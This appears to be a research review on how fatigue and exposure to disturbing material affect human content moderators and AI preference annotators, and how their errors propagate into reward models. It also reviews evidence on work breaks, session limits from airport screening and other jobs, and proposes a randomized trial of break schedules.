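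The researchers would need a log of what each moderator saw, for how long, and when they rested. They would also have to withhold individual answers from the employer. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who worried about the confidentiality of their company's wellbeing service reported more distress, and they might not answer an employer's questions honestly.

Assigning people to extra months of violent material would be unethical. But if a company planned to move all its moderators to harmless work for a while and could not move everyone at once, it could choose at random who went first. Researchers could then compare the judgments of moderators who had moved with the judgments of those still waiting, and any difference would be good evidence that recent exposure had affected the moderators' judgments.

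## Preference annotation: direct evidence and what can be inferred

Preference annotators sometimes see disturbing material too. Rachael Sawyer began rating Google's AI products in March 2024 through a contractor, GlobalLogic, and says nobody warned her that the job involved distressing content. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes her account of doing dozens of tasks a day with ten minutes for each. She says the pressure led to spirals of anxiety and panic attacks. An eight-hour shift would hold 48 tasks if each took the full ten minutes.

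### Pace, pay and the place of human labels

The time an annotator needs for a comparison depends mostly on how much there is to read. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories, each about 500 words long. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds a pair, so an annotator working eight hours without pauses would compare 69 to 267 pairs. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people choosing which of two short posts a moderator should review first needed only 13 seconds by their fifteenth pair.

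Pay varies at least as much. GlobalLogic first paid its full-time "super raters" $28 to $32 an hour and later hired people through other contractors at $18 to $22, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour, but that covers all AI training work, including jobs for doctors and lawyers. The same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* reports that, for a typical kind of work open to US residents, the best-paying platform advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one.

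The method of payment may also affect what looks like fatigue. The students who compared stories each got $100 regardless of how long they took, which works out to about $14 an hour for the slowest and $55 for the fastest. Unlike an hourly wage, a flat fee rewards annotators for skimming, so a late drop in care could reflect a wish to finish rather than fatigue.

Companies usually buy preference labels in batches. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a typical contract runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and buyers expect to throw out more of the early batches. Developers want labels on answers from their current models. If a developer updates the model during the contract, later pairs may be closer in quality and harder to judge, so agreement could fall from week to week even if no annotator is tiring.

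It is unclear how much of this work people still do. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown, and that many new teams skip human data because it is expensive and slow to collect. Software can directly check mathematical answers and whether a model followed some kinds of instructions. But professional workforces still produce datasets for the most popular models, and The Nation (2025) reports an estimate that Google alone may rely on as many as 12,000 contracted AI workers.

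AI judges do not get tired, but the order of items can still affect their decisions. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) describes an experiment in which three AI models accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. The other two showed similar patterns.

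AI judges can also be more uniform than the people they replace. In the story comparisons, a panel of AI judges favoured the model trained to reason at length in 59 of 60 pairs, while the students gave it 55% of their votes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, each person compared answers written with and without access to notes about that person, and an AI judge predicted their clear preferences only 59.6% of the time. Developers therefore need human labels, at least to check the AI labels, and a tired annotator's mistakes could lower a good AI judge's measured accuracy.

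### What neighbouring kinds of work predict

The table compares preference annotation with four better-studied kinds of work, using times from the studies described earlier.

| Feature | Watch-keeping | Breast screening | Telephone triage | Essay marking | Preference annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | About a second | About half a minute | 7 to 15 minutes | About 6 minutes | Seconds to 10 minutes |
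| Who sets the pace | The machine | The reader | Largely the callers | The marker | The annotator, sometimes within a limit |
| Response needed | Only to targets | Every case | Every call | Every essay | Every pair |
| Rare targets | Yes | Yes | Some emergencies | No | Only when checking for errors |
| Easy way out | Stop watching | Call the case normal | Refer the caller | Give a typical mark | Skim, or pick the longer answer |

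Watch-keeping experiments suggest that annotators will grow more cautious and have more lapses as they work, so an annotator checking long answers for a false sentence might let more errors through. Because she sets her own pace, her performance should decline less than that of Mackworth's observers. If she only has to choose the better answer, growing caution would have little effect except to make her rate more pairs "about the same".

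Breast screening is a better guide to how annotators check for errors because screening readers also work at their own pace. If annotators follow the same pattern, they will mark fewer errors late in a session, mostly leaving out doubtful ones but also missing a few real ones.

In telephone triage, the Scottish nurses showed a drift toward the easy option, but the Swedish study found no sign of one. Triage is also a poor comparison for annotation, because a nurse can protect both the caller and herself by referring the caller, while an annotator choosing between two answers has no equivalent safe option.

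Exam rating is the closest comparison when annotators score answers one at a time. If the same patterns hold, annotators should give more generous scores late in a session, as the search-result judges at Bing did, and become less accurate when they work for long stretches without a break, as the speaking-test raters did. In side-by-side choices, generosity cancels out, but annotators should still be more likely to pick the worse answer. These errors would be random unless annotators use a shortcut, such as judging by length.

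The size of that loss is harder to predict. The radiologists who read bone X-rays offer a rough guide, because their accuracy was measured as the chance of putting two cases in the right order. After a day's work, that chance fell by about three percentage points. Reading prose may tire the eyes less but be more demanding in other ways, so annotators' loss could be larger or smaller.

### Studies of preference annotators

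Very little research has followed preference annotators over time. The story comparisons come closest to a direct test, because the researchers logged how long each student spent on each pair and plotted the times to look for fatigue. The students' pace stayed stable. In a survey afterwards, four of the seven students reported no fatigue. Of the three who reported fatigue, one thought it would have changed their choices and two answered "maybe".

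A stable pace is weak evidence of stable judgment, because speed was a poor guide to quality in most of the work described earlier. The students also had seven days to finish, so they could stop whenever they felt tired. The slowest needed about seven hours, an average of one hour a day.

Agreement between the students could not have shown a decline either, because any two of them preferred the same story only 51.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to taste. Six of the seven students did tend to choose the same story overall as they chose on the quality that mattered most to them, such as emotional effect. Checking whether this tendency was weaker in late pairs of stories than in early ones might have been a better test of fatigue.

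A second paper on the same students, also titled *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* but subtitled *Depends on Who's Judging*, is more cautious. The possible reasons it lists for the low agreement include fatigue, noise, and a scoring guide that may not separate closely matched stories.

In the study of social media posts, people sped up, from 31.7 seconds on the first pair to 21.1 on the second and 13.2 on the fifteenth. The researchers attribute this to growing familiarity, which is plausible because the whole set took only about five minutes. A platform that used the first few items of a session as its baseline for speed would wrongly conclude that people had started rushing.

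Ghafouri and colleagues examined how consistently individuals rate similar items in two public datasets. In PRISM, people score AI answers, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a user's request is. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of PRISM cases and 36% of PluriHarms cases. One person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and zero to a reworded version.

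In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. If fatigue makes people inconsistent, it might also lower their harm ratings. But the rating scale may account for part of the gap, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

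Ghafouri and colleagues did not compare early ratings with late ones, so their results do not isolate the effect of fatigue. They argued that inattention cannot be the whole explanation for inconsistent ratings, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. But a tired annotator could easily pass an obvious check and still skim a difficult item. They also found that age, politics, personality and similar traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. Temporary states such as tiredness may therefore have contributed, but so may the wording of the item or the lack of a real opinion about it.

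Self-consistency would be a good measure for a direct test, but it needs far more repeated items than researchers have collected. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reported 68% self-consistency from only 75 repeats. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall from that rate within a session, a study would need about 1,400 repeated pairs from early in sessions and another 1,400 from late in them.

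Abdulmumin and colleagues kept better records of timing, but they studied sentiment labels rather than preferences. More than half of the fall in agreement among their three student annotators came between the fourth and fifth batches, from 0.82 to 0.64. The drop was sudden and came during a period of tests and deadlines, which is more consistent with outside pressure than with a gradual build-up of fatigue.

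This evidence cannot support a rule that preference annotators' work gets worse after two hours, or after any other set time. A labelling company that gives its customers such a figure should be able to show how it measured quality, how long a pause it counted as the end of a session, and that the same annotators did worse later in a session when pairs were in random order. A figure from much faster work, such as image labelling, should not be used instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch labels that change over time.

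### What an error does to a reward model

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a person prefers one answer. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 0.85 in A's favour gives 70%, and a gap of 1.10 gives 75%. The gap for a given probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Training adjusts the model's scores so that these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

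Suppose annotators pick the better answer 75% of the time when they are fresh, and fatigue later makes them record the opposite choice on a random one in ten pairs. Their accuracy falls to 70% (0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25%), a somewhat larger drop than the radiologists showed after a day's work.

If each correct label counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1, the average label is 2p − 1, which falls from 0.5 to 0.4 when accuracy drops from 75% to 70%. The random scatter in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the information in a set of labels grows with (2p − 1)². Matching the original information therefore takes (0.5 / 0.4)², or about 1.56, times as many labels. Individual labels also scatter slightly more at 70%, which raises the figure to 1.75 for repeated labels on a single pair.

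A developer with 100,000 labels would therefore need about 56,000 more. At four minutes a pair and $20 an hour, these would cost about $75,000 in wages. Even with the extra labels, the score gap would stay at 0.85 rather than return to the original 1.10, but the better answer would still score higher.

Extra labels do not fix a directional error. Suppose two answers are equally good and fresh annotators choose each half the time, but tired annotators favour the longer one enough to raise its overall share to 53%. The model then fits a gap of ln(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12, between the two answers, although the true gap is zero. With a million labels instead of a thousand, it would estimate the same 0.12 gap more precisely.

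The last stage of training can enlarge the effect of a gap as small as 0.12. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that, if training reaches its ideal end point, it multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The odds rise by 13% when λ is 1 and more than triple when λ is 0.1. Real training stops short of that ideal, and the result also depends on how the reward model scores all the other possible answers.

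A developer could look for a three-point change in its own logs. If pairs arrive in random order, about 4,300 labels from early in sessions and 4,300 from late in sessions would give it an 80% chance of detecting the change. That is a small number for a company that buys labels every week, but the comparison would be less precise if annotators shared the same shifts.

### The rater-state hypothesis

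Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a bias that comes from distress rather than long hours. They suggest that annotators under sustained strain come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them unconditionally and stay with the emotion longer before suggesting what to do. A reward model trained on these annotators' choices would push a chatbot toward the same style.

Strain could affect preference labels in two ways. A contractor might move people from safety labelling to preference annotation while they are still distressed by the earlier work. Preference annotators may also have to compare answers to users who describe abuse or suicidal thoughts.

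The hypothesis leads to five predictions:

- Annotators who have seen more disturbing content will prefer validating answers more strongly.
- Models trained on affected labels will show the style mostly in conversations about trauma or loneliness, and hardly at all in neutral ones.
- Models whose annotators worked under different conditions will differ most on emotional topics.
- With a distressed user, affected models will spend more of the answer on validation and less on redirecting the user toward help.
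- When a request falls between a safety refusal and emotional support, affected models will lean toward support.

Only the first of these directly tests annotators, and outsiders cannot check it because companies hold the data. The others concern finished chatbots, which could be warm for many reasons. A company might want a warm chatbot because users like it, or might adjust its tone after training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge these alternatives and say they have no direct evidence of such a change in preference annotators. The evidence they cite comes mainly from content moderation.

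The predicted direction is also uncertain. Some moderators describe becoming cynical and detached, and an annotator in that state might find a highly emotional answer irritating. If distress led some annotators to prefer validating answers and others to dislike them, the average label might hardly change.

Under this hypothesis, errors might not average out across a large workforce, because annotators often work in teams with the same employer, hours and material, and so may have bad weeks together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 annotators in five teams of 200, where each annotator gives one label and labels from the same team are assumed to have a correlation of 0.1. A standard formula divides the number of labels by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1, or 20.9, so the 1,000 labels carry as much information as about 48 independent ones.

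With 1,000 independent labels, the standard error on a 50% preference is 1.6 percentage points. With an effective number of 48, it is 7.2 points, so a three-point shift would be indistinguishable from sampling error. Adding teams in other places would help much more than hiring more people for the same teams, since doubling every existing team would raise the effective number only from 48 to 49.

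Nobody has measured this correlation among preference annotators, so 48 is only an illustration. The average shift does not depend on this correlation. In the same example, if a fifth of labels come from strained annotators who favour one style by 15 points more than usual, the overall shift is three points.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that the hypothesis would be weaker if logs showed that preferences stayed stable within sessions and over months, once researchers had allowed for changes in topics, models and instructions.

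### Reward models trained on swapped labels

Researchers can also corrupt labels on purpose and measure the effect. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models of two sizes (86 million and two billion parameters) on a public preference dataset from Anthropic after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in up to half of the pairs.

With the small model, the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were swapped. With the large model, it halved at 33%. In simple theory, the gap for closely matched answers halves at 25%, because swapping a share s of labels multiplies the fitted gap by 1 − 2s.

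The usual quality check barely detected the damage. Developers typically measure how often a reward model gives the preferred answer a higher score. With 10% of labels swapped, the same error rate as in the example of tired annotators above, this figure fell by only 0.9 points. The small drop is partly good news, because the model still ranked most pairs correctly, but a developer who watched only this figure would probably not notice that a tenth of the labels were wrong.

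Wu then used the damaged models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The more labels he had swapped, the less the selection improved the answers, and with 50% swapped it did no better than picking at random. Yet each damaged model gave its own picks higher scores as it had more answers to choose from. The undamaged model is an imperfect standard because the original labels were also noisy. The annotators had agreed with the researchers who collected the dataset on only about 63% of pairs.

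Random errors may also bias the finished model in a particular direction. As Wu swapped more labels, the correlation between the reward models' scores and answer length rose from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.39 with half the labels swapped. Labels swapped half the time contain no information about length, so this tendency probably came from the models rather than the annotators. If it holds more widely, careless labels could make a chatbot wordier even when the annotators don't prefer long answers.

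Errors on close pairs did the most harm. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the signal almost disappeared, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Tired annotators would probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but an annotator who guesses would get about half of them right, whereas Wu reversed every label in the group. Guessing would therefore weaken the signal from those pairs without training the model on the opposite of what people prefer.

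In another experiment, 50 people compared AI answers and then explained their choices. On a fifth of the pairs, the explanation page showed them the answer they had rejected, labeled as their choice. They failed to notice the swap 91% of the time, and many praised the answer they had rejected. Their explanations for swapped answers were as long as those for their real choices and took as much time to write.

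This suggests that asking annotators to justify their choices is a poor way to detect fatigue, since someone who chose carelessly could still write a convincing reason. It does not mean that 91% of preference labels are unreliable, because people saw only one answer on the second page and had no reason to expect a trick.

A more promising check would be to train one reward model on labels from the first hour of sessions and another on labels from the third, using the same annotators and pairs in random order. Wu found that statistical tests could detect swapped labels even when only 10% were swapped, if he trained several copies of each model and had a version trained without swaps for comparison. The first-hour model could serve as the comparison here. If the two models scored the same new answers differently, that would show that the late labels had changed, and whether they had shifted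 toward longer answers or some other feature. Nobody would have to decide which answer in each pair was better.

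## Trials and rules on breaks, session limits and task rotation

Employers have to decide how long preference annotators should work before a break, even if they don't know how quickly annotators tire. Other kinds of work already have such limits, and researchers have tested a few of them. The results often depend on whether the researchers measured accuracy, speed or how people felt.

### Resting and switching tasks

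Helton and Russell found rest better than a change of task, but their experiments were very short. Students saw a small oval flash on a screen every 1.2 seconds and pressed a key when it was 25 millimetres from the centre instead of 20. After two to four minutes, they spent just under two minutes resting, doing another task or carrying on. Then everyone did another block of the original task.

The table shows how well the 521 students in the larger experiment told the two positions apart. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

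| Activity during the interruption | Score before | Score after | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.860 | 0.913 | −12 ms |
| Remembering letters | 0.859 | 0.882 | +4 ms |
| Watching for a letter | 0.867 | 0.871 | +25 ms |
| Remembering positions | 0.863 | 0.853 | +18 ms |
| Carrying on | 0.874 | 0.831 | +41 ms |

Scores had averaged 0.900 in the first block, so the students who rested recovered completely. Switching tasks seemed to prevent most of the decline, but in the smaller experiment, with 266 students, those who switched to watching for a letter lost as much accuracy as those who carried on, although they slowed down less. An annotator who moves from comparing answers to scoring single answers is still reading and judging AI text, so this switch may not replace a rest.

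The students who rested also saw a countdown to the end of the break. Helton and Russell suggest that people rest less well if they have to watch for the task to resume. Their experiments lasted about seven minutes at most and tested only one block after the interruption, so they do not show how much rest people need after two hours' work or how long the benefit lasts.

In studies of longer tasks, the evidence that breaks improve mood is stronger than the evidence that they improve accuracy. Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues (2022), in *"Give me a break!"*, pooled experiments on breaks of up to ten minutes. People who took breaks felt more energetic (d = 0.36) and less tired (d = 0.35), but their performance improved only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant (d = 0.16). Longer breaks helped performance more.

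Crowd workers may also stay longer if the work includes diversions. In *And Now for Something Completely Different*, Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues (2015) put short, entertaining interruptions between tasks. More workers stayed, and the quality of their work did not change, so a platform could use diversions to collect more labels of the same quality.

Interruptions can also do harm. Lasecki, Rzeszotarski and colleagues (2015) found in *The Effects of Sequence and Delay on Crowd Work* that workers did worse when related tasks came out of order or after a delay. An annotator halfway through comparing two long answers may have to reread them after a break, so it makes sense to place breaks between pairs.

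### The 20-minute rule for airport screeners

Airport screeners in the European Union may normally view X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), they must then stop viewing images for at least ten minutes, but they can do other work at the checkpoint. The limit applies only when images arrive without interruption. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) did not change this limit.

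Under the rule, an airport needs three trained screeners to keep two viewing positions staffed. With a 40-minute limit and the same ten-minute pause, five screeners could cover four positions. Some airports have moved viewing to separate rooms, so screeners lose time walking to and from the checkpoint. If each changeover took two minutes, changeovers would take up 9% of the time with 20-minute turns and 5% with 40-minute turns.

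Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, says the limit probably came from laboratory research on vigilance, citing a conversation with an airport security expert. In those experiments, people watched for simple signals that soon disappeared, whereas a screener searches a complicated image and has to decide about every bag.

### An hour of screening in the laboratory

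Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) tested whether professional screeners could keep screening bags for an hour. Some of the 71 participants took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the others worked without breaks. Everyone took the test twice, several weeks apart. An eighth of the bags contained a gun, knife or bomb in one test, and half did in the other.

Fast screeners would normally see more images than slow ones, which could distort the comparison. The test therefore moved to a new set of images every five minutes, and the researchers scored only the first 24 in each set, which everyone had time to finish.

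Neither the screeners who took breaks nor those who didn't got worse over the hour, and breaks made no detectable difference to how well they found threats. Discriminability rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because people were warming up. However, those who worked without breaks reported more distress at the end.

The screeners' criterion also changed after the first 20 minutes, then stayed steady. They became less ready to report threats when threats were rare and more ready when threats were common. The researchers had told them how common threats would be, but the screeners apparently adjusted only after experiencing it themselves. A similar change in a labelling log could be mistaken for fatigue.

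The result depends on how researchers measure discriminability. The usual d′ assumes that the evidence from targets varies as much as the evidence from non-targets. In this experiment, the evidence from bags with threats seemed to vary about 1.54 times as much. Suppose harmless bags average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and bags with threats average 2 with a standard deviation of 1.54. If a screener raises the cutoff for reporting a threat from 1.0 to 1.5, hits fall from 74% to 63% and false alarms from 16% to 7%. Only the cutoff has changed, but d′ calculated with the usual formula would rise from 1.65 to 1.82.

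Buser and colleagues avoided this error by using a version of d′ that allows for the unequal variation. The error could also affect the Norwegian screening records, where d′ stayed nearly constant. If the evidence varies more among cancers than among healthy breasts, ability fell more than that d′ suggests.

### Four months at an airport

Even the test with fewer threats had far more than a real checkpoint does. Airports can still measure detection because their software inserts pictures of threats into some X-ray images, typically 1% to 4%, and records whether the screener notices them.

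In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) used these pictures to compare screeners at an international airport over four months. They randomly assigned some to view images for up to an hour and others to keep to the 20-minute limit. Both groups worked in a quiet room near the checkpoint.

| Average per screener | Up to 60 minutes | 20-minute limit |
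|---|---|---|
| Number of screeners | 22 | 19 |
| Session length | 34.7 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| Inserted threats detected | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent for a manual search | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Time per image | 3.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

None of the differences in performance was statistically significant, but the study had so few screeners that longer sessions could still have reduced detection by four to five percentage points. The researchers also excluded screeners who completed fewer than eight sessions, which could have made the two groups less alike. The longer sessions averaged only 35 minutes, so the study is better evidence about half an hour of viewing than about a full hour.

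Within the longer sessions, detection held steady when screeners viewed images at a low or average rate and fell when the rate was high, as it was for only about 15% of images. Buser and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez (2016). When screeners in that study viewed more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate for inserted threats fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

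The high rate may not have caused the misses. Buser and colleagues calculated it from the number of images each screener viewed per minute, so a screener who rushed would seem to have a heavier load. Some screeners may have started rushing late in a session, which would raise their rate and make them miss more.

Buser and colleagues suggest that airports could eventually allow sessions of 30 to 40 minutes if further trials give similar results. The 15 screeners who answered a survey about session length said, on average, that viewing became difficult after 39 minutes and that about 32 minutes was ideal. Their answers describe comfort, and the performance data cannot establish 40 minutes as the cutoff for safe accuracy. Differences between screeners accounted for over five times as much of the variation in detection as time, load and the other measured conditions combined, so choosing and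 training screeners may matter more than the exact limit.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite the airport study when explaining why breast-screening readers did not show the usual vigilance decrement. In both jobs, people largely control their own pace. Preference annotators usually do too, and these studies do not suggest that they need to stop every 20 minutes.

### Slide limits and interpreters' turns

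In cervical screening, laboratory staff search slides of cells for signs of cancer or its early stages. US rules allow one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and require them to spend at least eight hours on that many, an average of just under five minutes a slide. Congress ordered limits in 1988 after newspapers reported that staff at some laboratories were reading slides very quickly. A regulator chose the figure of 100 by judgment, not from a trial comparing daily totals.

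Elsheikh and colleagues (2010) later found that a small group of staff became less accurate when they read more than 100 slides a day with computer assistance. This supports some limit, but reading more slides in the same working day also leaves less time for each one, so the loss could come from haste, fatigue or both. An annotation company that copied the rule would limit pace as well as total work, and a daily cap on pairs would mean little unless the pairs were of similar length.

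Conference interpreters have stronger reasons for short turns. They listen and speak at the same time, and the speaker sets the pace, so they cannot return to a sentence they missed. They usually work in teams and swap about every 30 minutes. Moser-Mercer, Künzli and Korac (1998), in *Prolonged turns in interpreting*, asked a handful of interpreters to keep working for as long as they felt they could do the job well. The interpreters made more errors of meaning as their turns went on but did not seem to notice the decline.

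The study had too few interpreters to show that 30 minutes is better than 20 or 40. But it suggests that people may be poor judges of when their work has started to suffer, which is a problem for employers who leave breaks entirely to workers.

Air traffic controllers also work under limits, but *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* finds contradictory evidence on how long people should work without a break, possibly because the studies cover such different jobs. It also cites research in which fatigue and accident risk followed different patterns across work schedules, so a schedule that feels less tiring may not be the safest.

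### Imposed and self-chosen breaks

People who choose their own breaks can stop at a convenient point and adjust for a bad night's sleep. Buser and colleagues describe a study by Chavaillaz and colleagues (2019) in which novices took ten-minute breaks every 20 minutes, five-minute breaks every 20 minutes, or breaks whenever they liked during an hour of simulated baggage screening. Performance did not differ between the three schedules, and Chavaillaz and colleagues concluded that airports could let screeners choose when to take breaks.

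But the study had no group that worked without breaks. If an hour of screening does not reduce accuracy, as Buser's laboratory experiment suggests, any schedule of breaks will do equally well. The result would then not show that people choose their breaks wisely when their accuracy is declining.

The airport trial adds little evidence on this. Screeners could end a long session whenever they felt tired, but they recorded ending only 129 of 1,170 sessions early for reasons of their own. The longer-session group did report feeling more engaged, possibly because they had more freedom, spent longer away from the noise of the checkpoint, or knew they were testing something new.

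Self-chosen breaks have two further weaknesses. Wiehler's day-long experiment suggests that how tired people feel may be a poor guide to when they should stop, and workers paid per item lose money when they rest. A maximum session length and hourly pay that covers breaks would avoid both problems, provided workers could still stop earlier, for example if they felt unwell.

### Limits on disturbing material

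Employers limit exposure to disturbing material mainly to protect moderators' health, so a limit could be worthwhile even if it had no effect on accuracy. The evidence does not establish what the limit should be, partly because few of the moderators in Gauthier's survey spent more than four hours a day on such material.

A limit in hours also allows very different amounts of exposure. In four hours, a moderator would see 480 items at 30 seconds per decision, or 1,440 at ten seconds. A company could instead count the severe items each person sees, which its software may already be able to estimate.

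Sharing the work among more people lowers each person's exposure but not the total. If four people each view violent videos for an hour instead of one person viewing them for four, the total harm falls only if later hours do more damage than the first. The total could rise if the first few minutes each day do most of the damage. Longer periods away from such material, such as a week, would then be better than shorter sessions every day. Researchers have yet to compare these arrangements.

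Rotation can also reduce labelling quality. A safety rater who spends a week comparing ordinary answers has to remember two sets of rules, and may need practice when she returns to safety work. A rest between reviewing abuse material and annotating preferences would also be sensible, for her health and in case distress affects her preference labels.

### Schedules written for annotators

*BanglaMemeX* (Sakib, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually detailed break schedule. Three linguistics students in Bangladesh labelled 3,000 internet memes for humour, sarcasm and offensiveness, and explained what each one meant. They worked for 45 to 50 minutes and then had to rest for 10 to 15 minutes, away from the screen if possible. After a run of especially hateful memes, they had an extra 20 to 30 minutes of rest. They could also leave a meme that upset them for another day or another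 student.

The researchers set a limit of about 40 to 50 memes per person per day, because the students had said during preparation that they became less attentive after that many. But the limit may rarely have mattered. A meme took ten minutes on average, and the students worked six to seven hours a day including breaks. That leaves time for only 27 to 35 memes.

The total workload also looks heavy. Labelling took about 1,500 hours, or 500 hours per student if they shared it equally. On this schedule, that would take 86 to 111 days of work, and the project lasted three months. Unless the published figures are very approximate, the students must have worked almost every day, and frequent short breaks don't replace days off.

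Sakib and colleagues do not compare the schedule with any other or report whether labels changed between breaks. Their project shows that an annotation team can run such a schedule, but it provides no evidence that 45 minutes is better than 90. The extra rest after hateful material is humane whether or not it improves labels. Among schedules that researchers have compared, the closest example is still the speaking test, where raters were most accurate in a six-hour shift with three two-hour sessions.

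Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, designed a system that assigns each item to an annotator based on past accuracy, mood and fatigue. She tested it on simulated annotators, in batches of 30, with five datasets. The simulated annotators made fewer errors when the system took mood and fatigue into account.

The simulation assumed the fatigue effect that the system was meant to manage. Mortágua found no measured values for it, so she made accuracy fall by 2% after 50 labels and by another 2% after every 20 more, then repeated the test with 4%. If these are percentage points, an annotator who would otherwise be 75% accurate would fall to 67% or 59% after 110 labels. The system was also given these rules, so it benefited from avoiding annotators whom the simulation had made less accurate.

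A limit based on the number of labels would be hard to apply to real work in any case, because the time per label varies so much between tasks. Annotators who checked street images took 0.9 seconds per response and would have reached the 50-label threshold in 45 seconds, while a student on the meme project would have needed more than eight hours.

### A trial that an annotation team could run

An annotation team could measure the effect of breaks by having software randomly assign each annotator one of two schedules every morning. The schedules would differ in session length, but both would include two and a half hours of work and half an hour of rest before noon.

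| Time | Frequent breaks | One long session |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:50 | Work | Work |
| 9:50–10:00 | Rest | Work |
| 10:00–10:50 | Work | Work |
| 10:50–11:00 | Rest | Work |
| 11:00–11:30 | Test pairs | Test pairs |
| 11:30–11:50 | Work | Rest |
| 11:50–12:00 | Rest | Rest |

Comparing annotators on different schedules at the same hour rules out the body clock as an explanation for any difference between them. At 11:00, for example, an annotator on a schedule with long sessions has worked for two hours without stopping, while one on another schedule has just rested. Random assignment also prevents annotators from choosing long sessions on days when they feel well.

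The test pairs would be ones that the same annotator had judged several weeks earlier, soon after the start of a working day. They would look like any other pair. The software would randomly swap the left and right answers, because otherwise someone who always chose the left one would seem perfectly consistent. The main result would be how often annotators chose the same answer as before.

Suppose they do so 75% of the time after a rest and the team wants to detect a fall to 72%. The usual formula for the number of judgments needed on each schedule is

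n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.72 × 0.28) / (0.75 − 0.72)² ≈ 3,400

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. At four minutes a pair, each annotator would judge seven test pairs in the half hour. Fifty annotators would provide about 3,500 judgments on each schedule in 20 working days.

A three-point fall is small but worth detecting. If errors on the two occasions are independent, each late label would carry about 23% less information, by the same calculation as for tired annotators and reward models. Adding ten minutes' rest to every 50 minutes of work takes up about 17% of the working day, so breaks that prevented such a loss throughout the day would increase the total information collected.

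The team would also need to allow for clustering, because judgments by the same person resemble each other. If each annotator worked on only one schedule, with half the annotators on each, differences between people would add a lot of noise. Suppose those differences accounted for 10% of the variation in agreement, roughly their share for detection in the airport trial. With 140 judgments from each person, the team would need 1 + 139 × 0.1, or 14.9, times as many judgments. That is about 51,000 judgments on each schedule, and more than 700 annotators in total.

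When everyone works both schedules, the stable differences between people cancel out. An annotator's judgments from the same morning may still resemble each other, since anyone can have a bad day. If these daily differences accounted for 3% of the variation, the team would need 18% more judgments, and the trial would take 23 days instead of 20. Long sessions may also affect some people more than others, so adding annotators would be more useful than adding days.

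Annotators must be free to stop early, but this could bias the result. If the most tired people go home before 11:00 on long mornings, the test answers from those who stay will make the long schedule look better than it is. The team should report how many people stopped early on each schedule, and treat a large difference as a result in itself.

Measuring consistency alone would not reveal an annotator who has always preferred longer answers. The team could add pairs on which experts agree and check whether people on the long schedule more often choose the longer answer or call a tie. It should also record pace and ask how tired people feel, but report these separately from agreement. Breaks might make annotators happier without changing their labels, and an employer could reasonably keep the breaks for that reason.

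A smaller team could look for a larger effect. Before any allowance for clustering, detecting a fall from 75% to 69% takes about 870 judgments on each schedule, which 13 annotators could provide in 20 days. Finding no difference would not rule out a fall of three percentage points.
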